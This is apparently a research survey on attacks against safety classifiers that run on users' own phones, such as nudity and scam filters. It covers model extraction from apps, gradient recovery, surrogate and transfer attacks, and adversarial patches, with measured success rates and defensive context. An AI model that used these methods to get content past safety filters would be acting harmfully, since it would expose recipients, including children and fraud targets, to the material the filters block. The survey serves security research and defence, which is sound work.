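# Threat models for safety classifiers that run on hardware the attacker owns

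## What changes when a safety filter runs on the attacker's device

A guardrail classifier, or safety filter, is a machine-learning model that judges whether a system should allow, block, blur or flag a piece of content. Companies use these models to find nudity in photographs, fraud in text messages, malicious code in files and forbidden requests to chatbots. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes systems built around a generative model, in which an input classifier screens what the user submits and an output classifier screens what the model produces. Many safety filters are cloud-only. Their weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's outputs, stay on the provider's servers, so outsiders can only send content in and see what happens to it. Other filters now run on phones and laptops, where the device's owner can get to the weights.

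Suppose a messaging company installs the same nudity filter first on its server and then on its customers' phones, where it is just as accurate. To get a picture past the server, someone has to upload a version, wait to see whether the company blocks it, and try again. Each attempt leaves a record under an account, and the company may close the account after enough of them. On the phone, the filter is a file in storage, so the same person can copy it, disconnect from the network, and test as many altered versions of the picture as the hardware can process without the company knowing.

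### Scores, errors and what an attacker can see

A filter outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which ordinary software then compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a photograph that scores 0.83 triggers the blur and one that scores 0.79 goes through. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful items through (false negatives) but flags more harmless ones (false positives). *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report by security researchers on scanning software in users' devices, points out that messaging systems carry billions of messages a day, so one false positive in a thousand would leave millions of messages for people to review. An attacker only has to push one item's score across the threshold, and the defender has little room to respond by moving it.

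An adversarial example does this without changing the item much: it is an input that someone has altered so that the model misjudges it, although a person sees little or no difference. How hard it is to make one depends largely on what the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs and nothing else. White-box access means knowing the model's structure and weights, enough to compute how its output responds to any change in the input. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds knowledge of the training data in its general definition, but in discussing this kind of attack it asks only for structure and weights.)

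White-box access matters mainly because it lets the attacker compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the classifier's score. A photograph has millions of pixel values, and changing most of them at random barely moves the score. An attacker with the gradient knows whether to lighten or darken each pixel, and can move the score a long way with changes too small for anyone to notice. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and the altered message still has to make sense.

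Attackers without the gradient can estimate it from the scores a model returns, or use only its yes-or-no decisions to search for an input that gets past it. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Keeping the weights on a server therefore slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, and how well it works depends heavily on whether the provider notices the queries. Attackers can also avoid most of these queries because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. They can develop the input on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then use it on the closed model.

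Real attackers may not bother with white-box methods. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed inputs it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple image edits such as cropping, masking and blurring. None showed signs of mathematical optimisation. The sample would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a lack of white-box access is what keeps real attackers from evading a filter.

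### Why vendors put filters on devices

Vendors accept the exposure for several reasons. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on the security of AI models in phones, list the usual ones: personal data stays on the device, answers come faster without a trip to a server, and the feature works offline. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, add that rules in fields such as health care and finance often restrict sending data to outside servers.

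The decisive reason to run a messaging filter on the device is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants' devices read a conversation. The server can't read the messages, so it can't classify them. Meta's server software for detecting child sexual exploitation material therefore does not work on encrypted chats (iTnews, *Insta's AI finds nudes in encrypted DMs*). When Meta announced a nudity filter for Instagram's direct messages in April 2024, it said the filter would work in encrypted chats because the analysis takes place on the device (BusinessLive, 2024). For the same reason, WhatsApp's Scam Alert, an optional feature that Meta has begun to offer to beta users, runs on the phone to classify messages from strangers. Android's SafetyCore likewise checks images for nudity without sharing them with Google (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026, *More Android apps could soon save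 you from sending accidental nudes*).

On an encrypted service, the realistic alternative to an on-device filter is usually no automatic content check. Comparing an on-device filter with a cloud-only one shows what a vendor gives up by running it locally, but the vendor may never have had the option of running it on a server.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who is likely to attack a system, why, and with what means. For a safety filter, it must specify the asset to protect, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, the resources the attack requires, and who is harmed if it succeeds.

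Research on AI in phones has mostly treated the model itself as the asset, because competitors might steal it. Obtaining a usable copy, whether from the shipped file or from the device's memory, is called model extraction. About half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed protect intellectual property. None addresses adversarial examples, although roughly a third of the attack papers do. Those priorities seem reversed for a safety filter, since the vendor mostly needs to protect the correctness of the decision. Meta publishes the weights of Scam Alert so that outsiders can check that the model looks only for scams. Sometimes the training data is an asset as well. A model trained on illegal images may leak traces of them, and *Bugs in our Pockets* concludes that large parts of any such model would have to stay in the cloud.

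Attackers can want false positives as well as the more familiar false negatives. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes harmless pictures with subtle alterations. When ordinary users include these pictures in requests to an AI service, its guard model refuses the requests, and the users cannot see why. A false positive can do more harm if the filter reports its findings, because someone could send a person an innocent-looking file to get that person reported.

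An attacker testing a filter on a server uses up queries and accounts with each new attempt. When the filter runs on the attacker's own device, most of the work comes at the start, in extracting the model and getting it to run elsewhere. After that, each further test takes almost no effort, and the first person to succeed can share the copy with people who could never have extracted it.

Specialists disagree most about the last entry, who suffers. *Bugs in our Pockets* argues that client-side scanning, in which software on the device searches for forbidden material and may report the user, brings the user no benefit and works against their interests. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) disputes this for scanning aimed at images of child sexual abuse. It argues that the same software spares people unsolicited abuse images, can warn would-be victims before they share pictures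 of themselves, and limits the spread of images of past victims. The dispute matters to the threat model because if the filter serves the owner, an owner who switches it off has harmed nobody else and hardly counts as an attacker. If the filter exists to restrain the owner, the person it is meant to restrain has physical possession of it.

### Four positions from which to attack

In an owner attack, the owner of a device defeats the filter on that device, often without using machine learning. When an iPhone blurs an image under the Sensitive Content Warning, a setting for adults, the recipient can choose Show, according to Apple's instructions. Users of Scam Alert can ignore a warning, mark the chat as trusted or turn the feature off.

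The person using a phone may be unable to turn off a filter if someone else controls the settings. Apple's Communication Safety, for example, blurs nude or violent images on children's devices. If the parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 cannot view such an image until a parent enters it, while older children can click past the warnings. Even when a filter has no off switch, the owner has simpler options than adversarial examples. The owner can use another app or device, or tamper with the model, its inputs, its output or the code that acts on the output. If the app blurs a picture whenever the filter returns "nude", the owner only needs to change the line of code that applies the blur. The model may still classify pictures correctly, but the app no longer acts on the results. Tampering with protected files may first require jailbreaking the device, which means removing the operating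 system's restrictions.

In a sender attack, the attacker studies a copy of the filter on their own device to prepare content that the same filter will misjudge on other people's devices. The attacker cannot press Show on the recipient's phone or change its settings, so the content alone must fool the filter, and the model's gradients help the attacker craft it. The attack also depends on everyone running the same model. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) gives a small demonstration in which harmless pictures, altered using an extracted copy of the Android filter, arrived blurred in Google Messages.

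*Bugs in our Pockets* recommends varying detection algorithms across users where possible, so that a single failure does not enable an attack at scale. But varying models can threaten privacy, because a model tailored to one user could be used to spy on that user. Meta therefore built Scam Alert so that the company cannot send a particular model to a particular person, and it records every version in a public log before any phone receives it. The log also lets a scammer look up the models that targets might be running. Phones assign themselves at random to trial groups with different variants, so the scammer does not know which one a given target has, but every variant is public.

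In the proxy attack, the attacker uses a local model as a surrogate to learn about a different filter, often one on a server. Success depends on transfer, meaning whether inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. NIST cites work that attributes transfer to the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, so some of the factors are outside the attacker's control. A vendor that ships a small version of its server filter to phones may give attackers a better surrogate than they could have built themselves. The server's operator still sees the final attempts, but far fewer than if the attacker had done all the testing on the server.

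In an intruder attack, someone alters the filter on a device that belongs to another person. The intruder may be a criminal who has broken into the device or the system that delivers its updates, or someone in the owner's household. *Bugs in our Pockets* stresses that most threats to children come from people they know, and an abusive relative with the passcode to a child's phone can turn off the nudity filter. Of the four positions, only this one requires the attacker to get into a device they do not own, so it is the hardest for a stranger but among the easiest for a family member.

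### What the defender loses, and what remains

| What the defender relies on | Cloud-only filter | Filter on a device the attacker owns |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | The provider keeps them on its servers. | The attacker can copy them, unless encryption or secure hardware prevents it. |
| Query limits | The provider can slow or refuse a suspicious series of queries. | The attacker can test a copy without limit. |
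| Logs of failed attempts | Every attempt passes through the provider's systems. | Offline attempts leave the provider no record. |
| Power to ban an account | The provider can ban an account that keeps probing. | Offline testing needs no account. A ban can follow only when the attacker uses the service. |
| Immediate updates | One change on the server covers everyone. | Devices update at different times, and the attacker can keep the old version and study the new one. |
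| Control over what reaches other people | The provider can stop content before delivery. | Largely intact: the service can still limit or ban senders, and the recipient's own filter still runs. |

When a safety filter runs on the attacker's device, the provider can no longer reliably keep the model's weights secret or control queries to it, and these two losses reinforce each other. Anyone with physical access to the device, or with privileged software on it, can copy the complete model from storage, as Tsiatsikas and colleagues note. Secure hardware, an isolated part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the operating system, can make copying harder. But an attacker who can't read the weights can still run the filter and watch its output without the provider monitoring the queries. In 2021 *Bugs in our Pockets* called query control the only real known defence against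 attackers who try to extract training data from a model. Query control works only on a server that the provider trusts, where the provider can observe the queries and cut them off.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* observes that filtering on a live system produces evidence of how people evade the classifier, which developers can use to improve it. A server can also compare content across many accounts, which is how spam filters learn from the reports of millions of users. Vendors of local filters have mostly given up both benefits, citing privacy. Apple's *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy* (2025) says that Apple collects aggregate figures, such as the percentage of images that the filter identified as explicit, and that users can turn this collection off. Meta receives only approximate totals of the warnings that Scam Alert showed and of what users did next. A sudden fall in warnings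 might suggest that scammers had found a way around the model, but it would not show which messages got through. Tests on a copied model would not appear in the totals at all.

The speed of updates depends partly on design. *Bugs in our Pockets* reports that many Android manufacturers stop patching phones they no longer sell, so a fix may never reach some of the people who need it. Scam Alert avoids part of this problem by downloading its model separately from the app, so a new version need not wait for an app upgrade. A faster update helps against the sender attack, because the sender's prepared content may fail on the new model. It may achieve nothing against an owner who has blocked the update or removed the check.

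The table's last row shows the clearest difference between sender and owner attacks. A sender who has a copy of the filter still doesn't control the recipient's phone or the service that connects them, and must send the message through an account that the provider can limit or close. Encryption hides the message's content from the provider, but the recipient can reveal it. For example, a child who receives a nude image in iMessage can report the sender, and Apple may then review the image and act against the sender's account. Reporting comes too late to stop the first image, and it relies on the recipient to recognise the harm and act on it, which is hard for a child or for someone who is being defrauded.

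### From an exposed model to a working attack

Huang and colleagues divide attackers by where they interfere. An input-level adversary controls only the data that goes into the model, not the model or the device. A model-level adversary copies or changes the stored model. An execution-level adversary observes or disturbs the model while it runs, for instance by reading its decrypted weights from memory. In a sender attack, the attacker works at the model or execution level on their own phone, but only at the input level on the victim's.

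The paper considers model-level attacks often more practical, because the vendor ships the model to the attacker's own device. Execution-level attacks are also practical there, but much harder on a phone in someone else's hands. The paper rates control over inputs as a strong and less practical assumption, because users normally decide what their own apps process. That is true of an app that examines a photograph its user has just taken, but for safety filters, control over inputs is often the easiest part of the attack. A filter on incoming messages judges material that strangers choose and send, and in an owner attack the attacker is the user.

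Huang and colleagues also argue more broadly that exposure of a local model does not by itself make the deployed system exploitable, and this conclusion carries over better. The attacker may recover only part of the model, because the developer has encrypted it or used an unusual format. Phones generally hold models in a form that can run but cannot compute gradients, so the attacker may have to rebuild a version that can. The app also resizes and converts an image before the model receives it, which may remove a faint alteration that worked in the laboratory. Someone attacking another person's phone has to overcome all these obstacles and then deliver the content, while an owner who wants to see a blurred picture may only need to tap the Show button.

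## Surveys of mobile apps: how often models can be copied

Attackers need a copy of a filter before they can test it offline or compute its gradients. Since 2018 researchers have measured how hard it is to get one, mostly by downloading large numbers of Android apps, finding the machine-learning models inside and trying to extract them. The attacker in these studies is someone who installs an app on a phone they own. The studies used different samples and defined success differently, so their percentages are less comparable than they look.

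### Why model files are easy to recognise

Each app has its own program code, and anyone who wants to understand it has to work out what the parts do. A model, by contrast, is mostly a long list of numbers with a description of how to combine them. App developers rarely write the software that runs it. They use a shared framework that loads only files in a set format, so models from unrelated apps often look alike, and anyone who has read the framework's public documentation knows roughly what to look for. According to *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting such models, nearly half of the apps that use deep learning use the same Google framework.

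Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) published the earliest of the large surveys, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, and found that most models had no protection. The researchers knew of no framework that helped developers encrypt a model. They used "encryption" to include any custom format that the standard frameworks could not read, while later surveys treat the two separately.

### The 2021 survey

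*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, and copying a model from one of them took little more than downloading the app and unpacking it. The survey counted only encryption as protection. It classed a model as unprotected if the developer had merely removed or scrambled its descriptive text, because a thief could still run the model.

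The overall figure combines stores with very different rates. About 74% of the machine-learning apps from Google Play left their models unencrypted, compared with 34% from the larger Chinese store, which supplied most of the sample. Rates also varied by framework. More than 79% of the apps built on software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those built on Google's TensorFlow. The researchers attribute this partly to the encryption libraries that come with some frameworks. The unencrypted share is higher when counted by model file instead of by app, with 4,254 of 6,522 models unencrypted. The paper gives this share as 77%, but its counts come to 65%.

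The survey missed some apps. In a trial on 219 known machine-learning apps, the detection software missed 30, all of which used uncommon frameworks. Another 109 apps contained the software for running a model but no model, so they must have downloaded one after installation. WhatsApp's Scam Alert also downloads its model after installation, so the survey would not have counted a filter like it.

The same collection held 1,341 apps that sent data to a model on a cloud provider's server. Copying one of these apps doesn't give an attacker the model, which stays on the server. But Sun and colleagues found no security-critical uses among the server models they could identify. The sensitive tasks ran on the phone, especially liveness detection, which appeared in 872 apps and checks that the camera is pointed at a living person rather than a photograph.

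### Why encrypting the file does not settle the matter

Encryption stops someone who has only the app's files. But the app has to decrypt the model to run it, which leaves a readable copy in the memory of the attacker's phone for at least a short time. Encrypting the file several times does not change this, as Sun and colleagues found with a loan app whose developer had done so.

The researchers tried to recover encrypted models from 82 apps. In 53 cases they never saw the model run, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account to start the feature. They recovered 18 models from the other 29 apps. The paper reports this as a success rate of 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%, and 18 out of 82 is 22%. None of these figures is an estimate of how often encryption fails in general, because the researchers favoured widely used models and apps that looked easy to analyse,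 and allowed two hours for each app. They also deliberately used simple methods to show what a moderately skilled attacker could do.

Suppliers sell the same model to many developers, so each successful recovery affected many apps. The 18 recovered models were used, with the same protection, in 347 of the 866 apps that had encryption. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps. Such sharing would be most useful in a sender attack.

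Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak might lead to. Two said they lacked a practical way to protect their models, and one was waiting for hardware that could do it. The fifth, whose models were already encrypted, began work on stronger protection.

### Running a model without reading it

*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes software for using an app's model without obtaining a readable copy of it. The software identifies the part of the app that calls the model and makes the app run the model on inputs the researchers choose. The app's own code does any decrypting, so the attacker does not have to understand how the developer stored the model.

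The researchers identified 2,207 apps that offered on-device machine learning among 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play as of September 2021. After discarding those that crashed or had no recognisable machine-learning feature, they tested 1,511. They counted an app as a success only if the reused model gave exactly the same result as the app did in normal use. They succeeded with 1,250 apps, or 83%.

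Success here means unlimited black-box queries, not possession of the weights. Ren and colleagues tested this kind of access on an app that estimates whether a face is smiling. They trained a surrogate model on the app's outputs for a set of photographs, then made adversarial examples against the surrogate. With 3,000 photographs, 11% of the examples also fooled the original model, and with 24,000, 42% did. The operator of a cloud-only filter could have noticed or refused so many queries.

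| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps whose model the researchers could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| In a custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

The high figure for custom formats depends heavily on how success is defined. A format that only the app can read hinders an attacker who wants the weights, but not one who uses the app to read the file. The software failed more often than it worked only when models were encrypted, and few apps encrypted them.

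The 83% applies to a favourable set of apps. Ren and colleagues left out iPhone apps and assumed that each app contained its model and had no heavy protection against analysis. They examined 50 of the failures by hand and found that many came from limits in the analysis software. In two cases, the researchers had no suitable input, such as a heart recording, to give the model.

### Where the count of 200,000 apps comes from

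A larger number has since entered the literature. In their May 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that an earlier study analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and successfully extracted 16,500 models. That study is Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, and its result is more modest. The researchers gathered about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards and identified about 16,500 models in them. Many were duplicates, which left about 3,000 distinct models. Some 49% of all the models, and 34% of the distinct ones, had no protection. That makes roughly 8,000 files, or 1,000 different models, that anyone could have copied straight from the package. (The survey by Xu and colleagues happened to cover about 16,500 apps, so the same number also circulates with another meaning.)

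Nayan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether published attacks and defences work outside the laboratory. They reran the 2021 survey's method for recovering encrypted models from a running app; one of the team, Ruimin Sun, had co-written that survey. Their collection contained only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats the method could handle. They chose ten at random and recovered no complete, usable models. Some apps resisted the analysis, and others again required a foreign phone number or a bank account. The spread of new frameworks had also made models harder to recognise in memory.

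Ten attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and some of the obstacles had nothing to do with encryption. One was the need for an account at a particular bank, which would not have stopped a criminal who banked there. Still, the result suggests that the 2021 figure may not hold for newer apps, since people who knew the method well could not repeat its success on them.

Nayan and colleagues view encryption more favourably than the 2021 survey might suggest. They argue that even traditional encryption is highly effective against large-scale copying, because getting past it takes manual work on each app and some luck. Decryption is also fast, taking 0.02 seconds for a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone. They suspect that developers leave models unprotected because most available protections are tied to one vendor's products or one framework.

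A copied model may also be of little use if the attacker cannot tell from the file what kind of input the model takes or what its outputs mean. The attacker may then have to study the app's code to find out. This is less of an obstacle with a safety filter, because the vendor usually announces its purpose. Someone who extracts a nudity filter already knows that it takes pictures and that some part of the output means "nude".

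### What newer work adds

The Android figures are old. Ren and colleagues tested apps from 2021, and the yearly results in the 2024 systematization stop at 2023. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reconstructing models from compiled programs, still cites the 41% and the 66% from the 2021 survey as evidence of how exposed models are. It is hard to tell whether developers have become more careful. Nayan and colleagues found that the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023, but the surveys cover different stores and count different things, so their results can't be combined into a longer trend.

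Recent reviews mostly caution that models can be hard to copy. Huang and colleagues call model stealing "far from trivial", because developers may use custom encryption or unusual frameworks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, drawing on the 2024 study, note that methods that can take models from memory on a test bench often fail on real apps. Other defences go beyond encrypting the stored file and disguise the model's structure or run it in secure hardware.

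Researchers have also begun to study models on Apple devices. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, searched iPhone apps for models and compared them with the Android versions of the same apps. In the newest count, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang and Asante (2026) examined the models that Apple builds into its own systems and found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files.

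### Few of the models were safety filters

Most of this research aimed to measure the theft of intellectual property. Sun and colleagues estimated what a competitor would save by stealing a model instead of licensing or training one. The models they recovered mainly tracked faces, applied camera effects, read identity cards or checked for liveness. A liveness check is a security control, and fooling it could let someone take out a loan in another person's name, but the check does not judge whether content is acceptable.

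The recovered model most similar to a guardrail classifier was a malware detector in an app with about 5,000 downloads. Its developer had left the model unencrypted but had encrypted the description of its inputs, which were more than a thousand features of the program being inspected, such as the permissions it requests. Someone who copied only the model would have a working detector but wouldn't know what inputs to give it. Sun and colleagues also recovered the description. They concluded that an attacker could use both to get malware past the detector, but they did not try it.

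The surveys also had to work quickly, spending a few minutes or hours on each app. An attacker targeting one nudity filter can spend weeks on it and needs to succeed only once, so a patient attacker may still defeat an encrypted filter that a survey failed to copy. On the other hand, most of the surveys' successes involved only obtaining a model or being able to run it. Of the Android studies by Sun, Ren, Nayan and their colleagues, only the one by Ren and colleagues also changed a model's answers. In its smile-detection test, it did so less than half the time, without access to the original model's gradients.

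## Experiments on mobile models: what gradients add and how far attacks transfer

An attacker can usually run a model copied from an app but not compute its gradients, because the frameworks on phones leave out the software this requires. Earlier researchers therefore attacked mobile models through surrogates, as Ren and colleagues did with the smile detector. Later experiments partly show how much more an attacker can do with the gradients and how well an attack on one model carries over to another.

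### Getting the gradients back

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, assumed an attacker who had extracted the model from an app and had no help from its developer. They obtained 244 models in the most common mobile format from 173,905 Google Play apps. Existing software converted only 16 of these into a form that yields gradients, while the researchers' own software converted 226, or 92.6%. The other 18 contained custom-made or obsolete operations for which the software found no equivalent.

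Most of the converted models gave outputs that differed from the originals' by less than a thousandth of the output range. Conversion changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points on nine image classifiers for which the researchers had test pictures.

The researchers tested attacks only on those nine classifiers, which came from an earlier study and from Google's public model library. They compared two attacks on each classifier. The direct attack used gradients from the converted model, while the indirect attack used gradients from a surrogate, a similar public model that the researchers had retrained for the same task.

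Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite two success rates from this experiment without their conditions, 89.03% with gradients and 10.23% with ordinary black-box methods, and their summary table lists them next to "244 TFLite models". In the original paper, both figures are for one model, a general classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The two attacks also had different limits, since the black-box attack could change each picture a hundred times as much. With equal limits, the gap on that model is wider, but results for the other eight models were quite different. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified pictures that each attack made the model misclassify.

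| What the model recognises | Small changes, direct | Small changes, surrogate | Changes 100 times larger, direct | Changes 100 times larger, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (ImageNet) | 89.0 | 4.6 | 99.7 | 10.2 |
| Plants | 72.3 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 41.4 |
| Cassava diseases | 58.0 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 30.9 |
| Birds | 56.0 | 1.3 | 99.5 | 27.7 |
| Insects | 41.8 | 0.6 | 96.3 | 23.9 |
| Fruit | 2.9 | 0 | 99.6 | 4.0 |
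| Skin cancers | 1.9 | 0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Plant diseases | 0.8 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Sign language | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 12.4 |

With the larger changes, direct attacks almost always worked and surrogate attacks mostly failed. With the smallest changes, even attacks with full access to the gradients had almost no success against four of the nine models.

This comparison doesn't quite measure what gradients add to possession of a model, because an attacker who can run a copy without access to its gradients can still query it without limit, as well as use surrogates. Zhou and colleagues did try two query-based methods, but only to check that converted models reacted as the originals did, and they allowed much larger changes to the images. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), a paper on models for very small devices, reports that query-based attacks succeeded more often than its own surrogate attack but required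 thousands of queries per image.

An attacker can also use queries to train a better surrogate. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment on ten apps in which researchers recorded each app's outputs, trained surrogates on them, and then fooled the original models 66.6% of the time on average. Gradients probably make an attack faster and the alterations smaller, but a patient attacker who can run the model may manage without them.

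### Why lower precision is not a protection

Developers often compress a mobile model by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values for each. Rounding may then remove the effect of a tiny change to the input, leaving the output unchanged. A gradient measured from such changes is zero nearly everywhere, so the model appears immune to attacks that rely on gradients.

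But the rounded model still follows nearly the same curve as a smooth one. An attacker can compute the gradient on the smooth model, then change the input in that direction by enough to move the rounded model's output to its next value. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small differences in accuracy between their converted models and the originals to this change of precision.

Newer work mostly agrees. In *Breaking TinyML*, adversarial examples made on surrogate models also fooled 8-bit models running on real hardware, which contradicts earlier findings of poor transfer to compressed models. (The paper describes the attack as equally effective on full-precision models in one place and as weaker on them in another.) *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), which proposes a way of disguising models, warns that compressed models can have substantially different weaknesses from the originals. Its own test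 used milder, 16-bit compression, and at one setting the protection stopped 55% of attacks on the compressed model and 58% on the original. Compression may therefore make a particular adversarial example fail, but that is no reason to expect the next one to fail.

Attacks that visibly alter a picture can work even on severely compressed models. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) studied adversarial patches, which visibly change one area of a picture instead of imperceptibly changing all of it. The patches succeeded more than 70% of the time against models with 2-bit numbers, including models of a different design from the one used to make the patches. Most laboratory attacks rule out visible changes, but someone sending an unwanted nude photograph may not care whether the recipient notices a patch in the corner.

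### An identical file

How well an attack transfers depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. If the two are the same file, any image that fools the attacker's copy will also fool the victim's, provided both apps prepare the image in the same way. The sender attack relies on this.

Identical models are very common in apps. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 267 models from 101 Android apps and found that 182 were unmodified parts of one Google vision toolkit. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, counted 1,120 such models among 1,345. Models are also similar across operating systems. According to the 2026 review by Huang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues attacked models in iPhone apps through the companion Android apps. A vendor that protects its filter on one system therefore gains little if it ships the same filter unprotected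 on another.

### A relative built on the same base

Training an image classifier from scratch takes a lot of data and computation, so most app developers start from a public base model that has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes from a large general image collection. They then retrain the final layer alone, or many of the lower layers too, for their own task. Either way, the new model can inherit the base model's weaknesses, and anyone can download the base model and compute its gradients.

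In the 2021 study, Huang and colleagues set aside the 182 toolkit models and compared the remaining 85 with Google's public library. Forty-three of these (51%) had a structure at least 80% similar to a public model's, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give the share as 61%.

The researchers then attacked ten apps whose models were derived from the same family of small Google networks. They used each app's model file only to identify its base model, and made the adversarial examples on that base model. With ten pictures per app and 11 attack methods, 23% of the altered pictures fooled the app's model. When they started from a randomly chosen public model instead, 7% did, and none worked against six of the ten apps.

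Attack success ranged from 4% to 57% across the apps and was higher when the target model was more similar to its base model (a correlation of 0.93, from only ten data points). Each app was tested on only ten pictures, some of which may have been hard for the models to classify even without an attack. Against one app, nearly every method succeeded on exactly three of the ten pictures, even when it started from the wrong base model.

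Huang and Chen improved the surrogate. They assumed the same access to the app's file, identified the base, and retrained it to tell one chosen category from others, using pictures that the app's model had classified correctly. They successfully attacked 38 of 53 apps with retrained public models (71.7%), but they set no minimum share of pictures that had to fool an app for it to count as a success. In tests of 50 pictures per app, the attack succeeded on 94% of pictures for an app that recognises skin cancer, 76% for one that recognises traffic signs and 56% for one that recognises banknotes.

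The 15 failures don't show that those models were robust, because in some cases the app didn't include the list of categories, and in others the researchers couldn't find enough pictures, for instance of prostate cancer. Someone attacking a nudity filter would soon get past either obstacle. Both papers recommend defences, such as encrypting the files and altering the base model more thoroughly, but neither reports any response from the apps' developers.

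A much larger experiment suggests that the base may matter even more than these figures imply. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) retrained 21 public base models in various ways to produce 352 classifiers, and made about 20,000 comparisons between them. An attacker who knew only the base was nearly as successful as one with full access to the target, and much more successful than one using a query-based attack. The query-based attack was at a disadvantage, however, because it could query the target only ten times per picture. In Huang and Chen's laboratory tests, by contrast, most attacks made on the base alone succeeded less than a quarter of the time. The two studies used different attacks and different models, so success evidently depends on how an attacker exploits the base as well as on knowing which base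 it is.

### A model that someone else trained

The measurements closest to safety filters come from deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a person is genuine. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of preliminary training and five sets of manipulated pictures. They altered 2,000 fake pictures to pass as genuine, using each detector in turn as the surrogate, and tested the altered pictures on all the other detectors.

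With full access to the target, both attack methods succeeded more than 99% of the time. Against other detectors, the average success rate fell to 7% for the first method and 20% for the second. The first method did better between detectors of the same design, succeeding 21% to 32% of the time. To isolate each factor, the researchers compared detector pairs that differed in only one respect. For the first method, a shared design added the most, 22 percentage points. For the second, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training images added 19, both more than a shared design did.

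These averages describe an attacker who picks one surrogate without knowing whether the attack will transfer. Mamede and colleagues also considered an attacker with many surrogates, and counted an attack on a picture as successful if any of its altered versions fooled the target. Even without surrogates that shared the target's design or its full set of manipulated training pictures, the success rate rose to 64%. This is an upper limit, because the attacker still has to find out which version works. The experiment's design implies 60 to 80 versions of each picture, so trying them all would take far fewer queries than the thousands that some other attacks need.

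The newer studies confirm that attacks weaken as models become less alike. However, a filter that resists examples made on one unrelated model may still fall to examples made on another, so the 2021 figures do not establish that a filter is safe from attacks developed on unrelated models. Keeping the filter on a server prevents attackers from obtaining an exact copy, but much of that advantage disappears if the vendor built it on a public model that attackers can identify.

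### What can break transfer

Different training data is the best-documented obstacle to transfer, and it made a large difference to one of the two methods used against the deepfake detectors. Arakelyan and colleagues found that surrogates worked less well when the target's developer had retrained all the weights or had used specialised pictures, such as flowers or pet breeds. Their attack using only the base model was less affected in both cases.

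Apps also resize and convert pictures, which can hinder an attack, but attackers can prepare for some of this. The more transferable of the two deepfake attacks was designed to survive slight rotation, shifting, scaling and noise, although the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from that design. According to the 2026 review by Huang and colleagues, researchers have also reconstructed an app's own input-handling code along with its model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that 47% of the apps tested with this method were vulnerable.

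Updating a model should also disrupt attacks, but none of these studies compares successive versions of the same model. If a vendor lightly retrains the same base model, the new version will be similar to the old one, and some of the old adversarial examples will probably still work. Switching to a different base model should break more of them.

### Applying the results to safety filters

Most of the models in these experiments were ordinary image classifiers with many categories, and an attack usually counted as a success if the model gave any wrong answer, such as mistaking one bird for another. A nudity filter often has only two answers, and a sender with a nude picture needs the filter to label it as not nude. When Zhou and colleagues required a specific wrong label, direct attacks with the smallest changes succeeded on at most 19% of pictures for any model. With the largest changes,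 direct attacks succeeded on 72% to nearly 100% of pictures, while surrogate attacks stayed below 11%.

That test is also an imperfect match, because a classifier with many categories has many possible wrong answers, while a two-answer filter has only one. The deepfake detectors are a better guide because they also choose between two answers. Direct attacks on them nearly always worked, but the detectors were fairly weak and did only moderately well on unaltered pictures of mixed kinds.

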